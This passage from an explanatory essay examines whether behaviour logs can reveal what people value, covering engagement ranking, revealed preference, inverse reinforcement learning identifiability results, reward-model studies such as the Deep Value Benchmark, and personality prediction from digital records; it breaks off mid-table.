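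The table shows how the engagement-based list differed from the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the author's opponents | +0.24 |

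Across all tweets, engagement agreed slightly with what people said they wanted, since they slightly preferred Twitter's picks to the newest tweets. Twitter's picks also made them a little happier, as well as angrier. For political tweets, however, people wanted Twitter's picks less than the newest ones. The gap of 0.18 is modest, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if engagement showed what people want.

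The researchers then built a third list from the same roughly 20 tweets, using the ten that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's list, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side. The two lists also had similar effects on how readers felt about their own side, so ranking by engagement and ranking by stated wishes gave fairly similar results on political loyalty.

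This is good evidence against treating engagement as a measure of what people want, but only a limited test of personal logs. Milli and colleagues compared lists of tweets and did not record which of the 20 tweets each participant would have clicked on. Twitter's ranking could fail partly because it predicts engagement badly or learns too much from other users. Nobody used the third list, and half the tweets available for it had come from the engagement ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

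Wanting to see a tweet is also different from endorsing a value. A person who believes in hearing both sides may still say no to opponents' tweets because they find them annoying. The survey answers are more considered than clicks, but they are still quick reactions.

### When behaviour corrects what people say

Many economists would trust a log of someone's behaviour over their questionnaire answers when the two disagree. Saying that you care about the poor is easy and makes you look good, while giving money away is harder and not always visible to others. On this view, choices that require a sacrifice reveal what someone prefers, while questionnaire answers mostly reveal how they would like to appear.

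In the questionnaire study by Skimina and colleagues, people who said they gave to charity more often were barely more likely to value justice and protection for all people (0.05), and no more likely to value caring for those close to them (−0.01). Giving was more closely associated with valuing tradition and a stable society (0.13 each). Perhaps many people who say they care about others don't care enough to give money. Or people in this largely Catholic sample may have given because their church expected them to, in which case their giving reveals more about social norms than about concern for the poor. Participants also reported only how often they gave, not how much.

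Experiments with donations give slightly more support to questionnaires. Researchers have found that people who attach more importance to personal freedom and equal opportunities also give more to charity and contribute more to a common pool. Stated values are therefore related to behaviour, even if some people exaggerate them.

It is also hard to tell from a log how much a person gave up by acting. Suppose Maya has £20 a week to spare and gives away £5, while Lena has £400 to spare and gives away £20. Lena gives four times as much, but Maya gives up a quarter of her spare money and Lena only a twentieth. An analyst who wants to use sacrifice as a test of sincerity needs to know how much each person had to spare, which a record of donations doesn't contain.

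A costly act is also only evidence of what someone was willing to give up at the time. If Omar says he values his health but spends £60 a week on cigarettes, his purchases are a good reason to doubt that he will stop smoking next week. They are a much weaker reason to conclude that he doesn't care about his health, particularly if he has also paid for three courses to help him quit.

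## Could unlimited choice data reveal what someone values?

Economists who trust people's choices over their questionnaire answers can use revealed preference, a theory Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists using the theory infer that she prefers the one she bought. Computer scientists have since applied much the same principle to long series of actions.

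Real logs are short and full of gaps. A person's values are identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would single out one answer. Even if Maya's log went on forever and recorded every choice correctly, her values would not be identifiable unless the analyst added assumptions that the choices can't confirm.

### What consistent choices establish

Suppose Maya spends £10 a week on pasta and cheese.

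| | Pasta, per packet | Cheese, per packet | Maya buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 pasta, 4 cheese | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 pasta, 2 cheese | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought week 2's basket and had £2 left over, so she seems to prefer week 1's basket. In week 2 she seems to have the opposite preference. No fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases if she would always rather have more food than less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record contains no such contradictions, either directly or through a chain of baskets, some fixed utility function explains all of it.

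Consistent choices therefore show that Maya acts as if she were maximising something, but not what it is. Someone who always clicks on the first product in a list sorted by price can pass a consistency test as easily as a miser. A contradiction doesn't prove that she has no stable values either, because she may have been choosing for guests who love pasta in week 2.

To infer people's preferences from their purchases, an analyst has to assume that they noticed the alternatives, knew what they would get from each, and made no mistakes. The first assumption is false for the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. The second is false for Maya if she wrongly believes that brands don't differ, and the third is false for Omar if he keeps failing to give up smoking.

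Economists usually explain choices that look random by assuming that people chose the best option given everything they knew, and that the researcher knew only part of it (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If Maya avoids the cheap fish one week because a friend has warned her about it, a researcher reading her log sees only an unexplained expensive purchase.

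These assumptions let economists predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contain little evidence of what would happen under a low tax. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated how they would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on its assumptions, which the original data can't fully test.

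### One subscription, three motives

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward. The usual assumption is that the person is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise

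R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where *R₀* is the reward now, *R₁* the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and is lower for less patient people.

Suppose Omar can be in one of two states each month, subscribed to a film service or not. He joins at once and never cancels. The table gives three rewards that would explain this if γ is 0.9.

| What Omar does that month | He enjoys being subscribed | He loves joining and dreads cancelling | He doesn't care |
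|---|---|---|---|
| Stays unsubscribed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joins | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Stays subscribed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If he enjoys being subscribed, joining and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If he enjoys only the act of joining, he gets all 10 in the first month and nothing afterwards. In both cases, he would lose 1 by joining a month later or by cancelling for a month. If he doesn't care, joining and staying is as good as any other plan.

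The noisy choice formula used in preference learning rules out the constant reward in the last column, because someone who didn't care would join or cancel at random. But it can't separate the first two. They differ by what researchers call potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Φ can assign any number to each state, and here it assigns 10 to being subscribed and 0 to not being subscribed. Since there are infinitely many choices of Φ, infinitely many rewards fit Omar's behaviour equally well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

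### Which differences matter?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards are consistent with various kinds of data, and when the remaining ambiguity matters. Potential shaping never changes which plan is best, even in a new environment, as long as the discount stays the same. The ambiguity it creates therefore doesn't matter if we only want to predict Omar's choices, but it does if we want to know whether he enjoys his subscription.

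If the discount changes, the two rewards can lead to different choices. Suppose Omar is now much less patient, with γ at 0.5, and the service introduces a joining fee that costs him 5. If he enjoys being subscribed, joining is worth only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so he won't pay. If he loves joining, he still gets 10 at once, so he will pay.

Uncertain outcomes create a more serious ambiguity. Suppose Maya's shop sells a surprise box that contains staples half the time and delicacies the other half. The box is worth 5 to her on average, and doing without it is worth 3. With β = 1, she orders it in 88% of weeks. She may value staples at 10 and delicacies at 0, or the reverse, and her orders would look the same no matter how many weeks were logged. But if the shop starts putting staples in nine boxes out of ten, the box becomes worth 9 to her in the first case and only 1 in the second, and in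 the second case she would mostly stop ordering it.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the probabilities of outcomes change in enough situations, the reward learned in the old environment can amount to almost any reward in the new one. The proof assumes that rewards depend on outcomes, which is reasonable for a surprise box.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards a person assigns to situations they never reach, such as a pay rise in Maya's case. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this out formally. Watching people in several environments does narrow the range of possible rewards, provided the analyst knows how they turn their wants into actions.

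### What if we don't know how someone makes decisions?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that last condition. They describe a person as a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is very short, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

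If Maya always buys the cheapest product, all of these descriptions fit.

| How Maya chooses (planner) | What she wants (reward) |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option by her own standards | To spend as little as possible |
| Picks the worst option by her own standards | To spend as much as possible |
| Buys the cheapest product whatever she wants | Nothing, or anything at all |
| Picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what she does in each situation |

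The second row reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. Observing Maya in more environments wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and each row still fits all of that behaviour.

An assistant that settled on the wrong row could do a lot of harm, for example by spending all her money. Being cautious would not protect it either. Whatever it does, its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) would be at least half the worst possible regret under some reward compatible with her behaviour.

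### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most people would reject the last three rows as too complicated. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward that fit Maya's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. The program for the third row needs little else, only an instruction to do the same whatever she wants, so no other description can be much simpler. This would hold even if thrift explained her purchases very compactly, because the third-row program could work out what a thrifty shopper would buy and then have Maya buy it by reflex.

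The second row has only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether Maya loves or hates saving money.

A realistic description would probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer, but the reversed-reward problem doesn't depend on that conjecture.

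Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that makes the sensible description of Maya the shortest, but they would first need to know which description was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" that behaviour alone can't supply, such as that people usually choose what they want.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

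The assumption that people choose better options more often is only roughly true, so researchers have studied how much the errors matter.

Some wrong assumptions about how a person chooses do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an analyst who assumes noisy choices will still identify the best course of action if the person takes the best action most often in every situation, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Getting the amount of noise wrong does no harm either, because it only rescales the reward. The result about mistakes does not hold for an analyst who assumes perfect choices.

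Errors about how much people discount the future, or about the likely results of their actions, are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error of either kind can produce a badly wrong reward. They measured the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action in the same order. The standard methods can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

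An extreme version of Omar's love of joining shows how this can happen. Suppose he gets a reward of 9,001 for joining, −999 for each further month, and −10,000 for cancelling. If γ is 0.9, his best plan is to join and stay. If γ is 0.901, he should never join. An analyst who sees him join and stay, and assumes γ is 0.901, will conclude that he likes being subscribed. But with γ at 0.901, never joining would be the best plan under his true rewards.

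Hardly anyone has motives as finely balanced as these, so the theorem shows that inferences can go badly wrong, not that most do. Skalse and Abate accept that analysts might avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards, as long as they don't also rule out the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found a worst case in which a tiny error about behaviour leads to a huge error in the reward. To construct it, however, they had to imagine a person whose bias affects exactly the actions in the data and almost nothing else. Under two further conditions, they proved that

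average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D,

where *D* measures how far the assumed behaviour differs from the real behaviour in the situations that the person meets. Halving *D* therefore halves the largest average error that the formula allows.

The first condition is that a single reward fits the behaviour best. The second, called strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least *c* as the reward changes. Roughly, once raising one of the numbers in the reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

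The guarantee can still be weak. In the earlier example, Maya chose between two packets of pasta, and *w* was how much she disliked paying an extra pound. If *w* can be as high as 3, *c* is at most about 0.045, so a *D* of only 0.01 allows a typical error of about 0.7 in *w*. When someone almost always buys the cheaper packet, her choices reveal little about exactly how much she dislikes paying more.

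Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated people in simple mazes and in a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real people playing the game. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways to reach their landing site. An analyst who assumed expert play would therefore be wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made their model of the players more realistic, its estimates of the intended landing site steadily improved.

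This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the target themselves, and the model had to infer only one number, the target's horizontal position. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases several rewards fit equally well, which breaks the first condition. An analyst can get a single answer for Maya by estimating only *w*, but can't tell from *w* whether she is thrifty or has a low income.

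Knowing the type of error a person makes may matter more than knowing its exact size. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming random mistakes led to very poor inferences when people actually had a systematic bias, such as caring too little about the future. Knowing the type of bias often improved the inferences greatly, even if the analyst got its strength wrong. This helps only if the analyst can find out which biases a person has. Otherwise the method will still produce a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward need not be the person's own.

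### When people do what they would rather not

Some people regularly do things they wish they didn't, which breaks the assumption that they take the best action most often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating nearly a whole bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want or making it harder for them to stop.

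They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post or video, and the considered self thinks ahead. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another item with probability *p*. Each item is worth *v* on average until the considered self has had enough, and nothing after that. The user also gives up *W* per item by not doing something else. If the user visits at all, the averages are

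items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered self decides whether to visit and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose Omar's *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
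| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Even harder | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees Omar's sessions lengthen from 5 items to 8 can't tell from the length whether he is better or worse off. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, his sessions lengthen until he gets no benefit, and then he abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. They also show that content can become more tempting and more valuable at the same time, so engagement may be a good guide to users' benefit only up to a point.

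In this model, Omar's decision to visit is better evidence of what he wants than the length of his visit, because only his considered self makes that decision. Real people also open apps out of habit, so an analyst couldn't rely on this. The model is a theoretical argument, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not test on people. It also treats the considered self's preferences as Omar's real ones. Many people would agree, but this is another normative assumption, and an analyst can't confirm it from a log of his viewing.

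### How do people manage?

People infer each other's goals every day, often successfully, which may seem to contradict the pessimistic theorems. Armstrong responds to this objection in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a blog post in which Alice plays poker against Bob. When Alice matches his bet, she may want his money and expect to win, or she may be in love with him and hope to lose. Readers had pointed out that her behaviour elsewhere, such as how she responds when he flirts or what she tells her friends, would settle the question.

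Armstrong replies that someone could in principle love Bob and still act in every situation as if she cared only about money. We ignore this possibility because we have similar ideas about what people are like. He therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests giving machines the assumptions that people already use.

A commenter objected that extracting those assumptions from people is just as hard as extracting their preferences. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but thought it could be done by studying how people represent situations in their minds and judge some outcomes better than others. Two minds can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so looking inside them would avoid the theorem, but it would require much more than a behaviour log.

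Shared assumptions rule out the strangest descriptions of Maya, such as that she longs to spend money and always does the opposite. But they don't help us choose between thrift, low income, the shop's sorting order and a belief that brands don't differ, because all of these are plausible explanations of human behaviour. A neighbour who saw only her receipts couldn't choose between them either. In practice, the neighbour might know where she works, or could ask her.

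People can also be wrong when they agree, and they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

### Does the answer have to be unique?

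Many practical uses don't require one right answer. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a system needs to know what a person really wants if it is designed to understand them, but not if it is designed to imitate them.

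Google Maps shows that estimates of people's preferences can be useful even when their choices have more than one possible explanation. According to Rawat and Rust, its researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If drivers avoid a road that has a hill and potholes, the app can often recommend another without determining which of the two they dislike. But if the council repairs the potholes, the best recommendation depends on which it was.

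This reply works for predicting Maya's next grocery order, because all four explanations imply the same order, but it doesn't work for identifying her values. If she got a pay rise, an assistant that had concluded she was thrifty would keep buying the cheapest pasta and put the extra money into savings, even though she might have been waiting all year to buy better cheese.

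## Do preference-learning models pick up the value or a surface feature?

When several explanations fit Maya's purchases equally well, a preference-learning model predicts her next purchase from one of them or from a mixture. Researchers have tested whether models rely on a person's values or on surface features that happened to accompany them, such as an assistant's tone. In the most direct test so far, language models mostly relied on the surface feature.

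### Learning from pairs of options

The standard model for learning from choices between two options is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score *s*. The chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. This is the choice formula used earlier for Maya's pasta, limited to two options, and the kidney-allocation study fitted models of the same form. Developers of language models also use it to train a program called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers so that those judgements are as probable as possible.

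To score options that nobody has compared yet, the model has to use their features. Suppose Lena has chosen 20 times between a family doctor who explains treatments thoroughly and a specialist who rushes, and picked the family doctor 19 times. The model gives one weight to thorough explanations and another to family medicine. The best fit makes the two weights add up to ln(19/1), or 2.94, but any split of that total fits equally well.

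| Weight on explanations | Weight on family medicine | Thorough family doctor over rushed specialist | Thorough specialist over rushed family doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |

More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, so the split between the two weights depends on the training method. A common method starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps, with larger steps for features recorded as larger numbers. If the programmer records each feature as 0 or 1, this method produces the middle row. If the programmer instead records family medicine as 0 or 2, with the same data on Lena, the predicted chance that she picks the thorough specialist over the rushed family doctor falls from 50% to 15%.

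This ambiguity would disappear if Lena made enough choices between thorough specialists and rushed family doctors, whereas some of those in the previous section would remain even with unlimited data.

### Features that usually go together

Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of the problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They used a fixed formula to label one answer in each pair as "preferred", giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data.

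| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new answers with the same correlation | Accuracy on answers with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on answers like the training data would see accuracy fall by less than two points from the top of the table to the bottom, and might conclude that the correlation did no harm. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

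With enough data, a model could still separate features that correlate at 0.9, but one person's log may never be long enough. In ordinary linear regression, estimating each weight to the same precision takes about five times as many observations (1/(1 − 0.9²)) as it would if the features were unrelated.

People's goals can also correlate with the circumstances in which we observe them. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated users who judged answers either by how helpful they were or by how harmless they were. When each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, all three models they tried were less than 55% accurate at predicting how a group would judge answers to the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts. A model designed to ignore the type of prompt did better than a simple one, but it needed some mixed examples in its training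 data.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when a value and a surface feature explain someone's choices equally well. They paired 11 values, including honesty, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, with 20 style preferences, such as formal or informal address.

In one example, a user repeatedly chooses legal software that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over software that corrects past errors and sends few updates. The test question swaps the update frequencies, so the harm-avoiding software now sends few updates and the error-correcting software sends frequent ones. A model follows the value if it predicts that the user will still choose the harm-avoiding software.

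The researchers built 400 such combinations, set in fields like healthcare, finance and education, and asked nine models 12,000 questions each. The models had no extra training. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices, followed by one test question.

On average, the models followed the value in 30% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

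| Condition | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| 5 earlier choices | 31% |
| 20 earlier choices | 30% |
| 40 earlier choices | 30% |
| Instruction to go by the user's underlying values | 33% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 25% |

Larger models did no better overall. In three of the five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often. The kind of value mattered more than model size. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in 42%, but did worst on honesty and self-improvement.

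The researchers also tested their materials on people. Participants could usually distinguish the values from the style preferences, and they matched the written options to the intended value and style in 98% of trials. When told which value a user preferred, they predicted in 91% of trials that the user would choose the option expressing it. Badly written options are therefore unlikely to explain the models' low scores.

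### What does a score of 30% mean?

The user's earlier choices fit both the value and the style perfectly, so a model that follows the style is not making a logical error. It has to rely on its prior expectations about what people usually care about, and more examples that fit both explanations equally well can't change those expectations. We should therefore expect the flat results for 5, 20 and 40 examples even from an ideal reasoner, if it initially thought the style was the more likely explanation.

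Models scored 33% when they were told to go by the user's underlying values. That result is harder to excuse, because the instruction settles which explanation to use. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models struggle to work out which value lies behind a set of choices. When the researchers named the value, as they had for the human participants, the models predicted the matching option 95% of the time. But that task was also easier because it included no earlier choices that favoured a style. The models may have identified the value in the main test and still been swayed by the style.

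We also don't know how people would score, because none of the human participants took the main test. Someone who saw a customer choose frequent updates 40 times might well predict frequent updates too.

The benchmark's users were invented, so no model was tested on a real person's values. The values were also about how AI tools should behave, which may differ from the values a user tries to live by. The benchmark is deliberately a worst case, since a value and a style rarely go together perfectly in a real log. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models released in 2026. Newer models may score quite differently, so the test's design will probably stay useful for longer than its scores.

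### Inferring a reason for each choice

One possible remedy is to have a model infer why someone made a choice before generalising from it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question and two answers and asked, for each answer, for a short description of a person who would prefer it. For instance, a person who prefers a short answer might be "direct and to-the-point".

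Another model, GPT-4o, checked each description by reading it and predicting which answer the person described would prefer. Its predictions were right for 91% of the descriptions from the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B. For Llama's descriptions, accuracy was only about six percentage points lower when the person would prefer the less popular answer than when they would prefer the more popular one.

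This is useful for anyone who wants to serve people with unusual tastes, but it is a reason for caution when inferring values. If a model can justify either choice almost equally well, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is true. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that many descriptions fit the same choice. In their example, someone who asks what to eat and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may be vegetarian, enjoy enthusiasm or prefer short answers. The 91% therefore measures how often a description would account for the choice. The researchers had no record of why the real person made it.

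A smaller model trained on choices with descriptions attached adapted its answers to a stated description better than one trained on the choices alone. Eight students also wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated the results. The improvement was clear on one set of questions and slight on the other. This shows that the model can use a description it is given, which is a different skill from finding the right description of Maya in her purchases.

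### Learning what a value means before weighing it

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to rate how well an action serves each value, using comparisons on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It then estimates from a person's observed choices how much weight they give to each value.

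The researchers illustrate this with two routes. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the motorway takes 2.1 of time and 1.2 of fuel. For a driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, the weighted total is 2 × 1.8 + 2.0 = 5.6 in the city and 2 × 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.4 on the motorway, so she takes the motorway. Someone who saw only this choice might think she cares more about fuel than time.

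The method recovered the weights almost perfectly in a simulation of firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving lives regardless of risk. It was less successful with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai, whose values were sustainability, comfort and speed.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Estimated weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

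The estimated weights reproduced this driver's routes exactly and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. But they gave some weight to sustainability, which the driver did not care about at all. Fast roads on this map also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The error would matter on a new road that was faster than the alternative and equally comfortable but used much more fuel. This driver would always take it, but the model would predict that the driver avoids it if it used more than about three extra units of fuel for each unit of time saved.

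Learning beforehand what each value means therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity when two values usually favour the same action. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the method already had each simulated driver's complete decision rule.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes real logs difficult to interpret. The simulated people acted on their values and considered anything else only to break ties, and the researchers knew in advance which values were relevant. The simulated people also agreed on what each value meant, while real people may disagree. To one person, thrift could mean buying the cheapest boots, while to another it could mean buying an expensive pair that lasts ten years.

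The same group has started to use data from real people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues applied a related method to travellers' stated choices between train journeys and grouped travellers with similar weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this grouping to sequences of decisions. Both papers still assume that a society largely agrees on what each value means.

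### Adjusting for the circumstances

Other researchers try to remove the influence of circumstances statistically. Suppose an online shop shows cheap and expensive products equally often. Customers buy 40% of the products they see at the top of the page and 10% of those lower down, whatever the price. The shop puts cheap products at the top 80% of the time and expensive ones 20%. Customers will then buy 34% of the cheap products they see and 16% of the expensive ones, and will look thrifty even though price made no difference.

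An analyst can correct this by calculating the purchase rate separately for each position and then averaging over positions in the same proportions for both kinds of product:

P(buy | do(cheap)) = Σ P(buy | cheap, position) · P(position).

The "do" means the analyst imagines setting the price independently of the position. The answer is 25% for both cheap and expensive products, so the apparent thrift disappears.

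Logs often omit the relevant circumstances. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) proposes inferring them by sorting records into groups that seem to come from similar environments, then adjusting for the groups. This might help if Maya's shop sometimes changed its layout without recording the change. If the shop always listed cheap products first, no adjustment could separate the effect of price from that of position, because the logs would contain no expensive products at the top of the page.

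### Preferences in unseen domains

A model that has learned someone's values should be able to predict their choices in a domain it has no records of. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether personality traits can link a person's preferences across domains. They gave language models a few of a user's preferences from other domains and asked them which of four options the user would prefer. They used an existing set of questions and a new set that covers the Big Five traits more evenly.

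| Preferences shown to the model | Accuracy, existing questions | Accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% |
| Preferences reflecting various traits | 68% | 29% |
| Preferences reflecting the trait relevant to the question | 83% | 63% |
| Relevant preferences plus unrelated ones | 73% | 62% |

The models could therefore apply a trait to a new domain when somebody had already picked out the relevant preferences. Real records don't mark which preferences are relevant. When a program had to find them itself, accuracy was 30% with a standard search and 43% with one trained to look for personality, compared with 25% for guessing.

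Even these figures may be too optimistic about real people. The researchers generated the new preferences to express particular traits, so traits explain them by design. In the studies of real people described earlier, traits explained little of how individuals differed in their reactions to situations.

Tests on shopping records suggest that models transfer knowledge about similar products more easily than anything as broad as a value. In *MemoryCD* (2026), customers' electronics histories reduced GPT-5's average error in predictions about home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30. The same customers' book histories helped much less, and often hardly at all. Electronics and kitchen goods share features such as brand and durability, which books mostly lack. A value such as thrift should in principle show in all three categories, although book choices may reveal little about how people weigh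 price against quality.

Better methods can reduce the drop in performance on new domains. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a method that cut the drop by about half, to six percentage points, on five unseen domains. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents a method that condenses a person's behaviour into a written summary. Summaries based on behaviour in one domain, such as product recommendation, transferred to conversation better than the alternatives tested.

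Newer models still depend heavily on evidence from the right domains. *LUNAR* (2026) tested models including Kimi K2.6 on behaviour logs, with questions that called for evidence from several domains of a person's life. The stronger models personalised their answers well when they had records from every relevant domain. When they had records from only one, they scored much lower, in some cases lower than on questions about a single domain.

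## What do digital records reveal about personality and values?

A model that transfers preferences poorly between domains may still predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire well. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have tested this by asking volunteers to fill in a questionnaire and share their digital records. Models can predict most broad traits from these records to some extent, occasionally about as well as a friend could. There is much less research on values, and its results are weaker.

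### Likes, phones and bank accounts

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel collected the Facebook pages that about 58,000 American volunteers had "liked", an average of 170 each. They condensed each person's likes into 100 numbers and fitted a model that predicted questionnaire scores from those numbers. Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared such predictions with the judgements of people's friends. The predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgements and 0.58 for a spouse's.

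Other researchers have used records that people don't make for an audience. Clemens Stachl and colleagues (2020) collected 30 days of phone data from 624 volunteers, including their calls, music, apps and movements. The data predicted openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but not agreeableness. Joe Gladstone, Sandra Matz and Alain Lemaire (2019) used two million bank transactions. Spending predicted the Big Five poorly. It was better at predicting materialism, the importance a person attaches to owning things.

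The last column below converts each correlation into a probability, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Records | People | Questionnaire | Correlation | Chance that the person with the higher prediction really scores higher |
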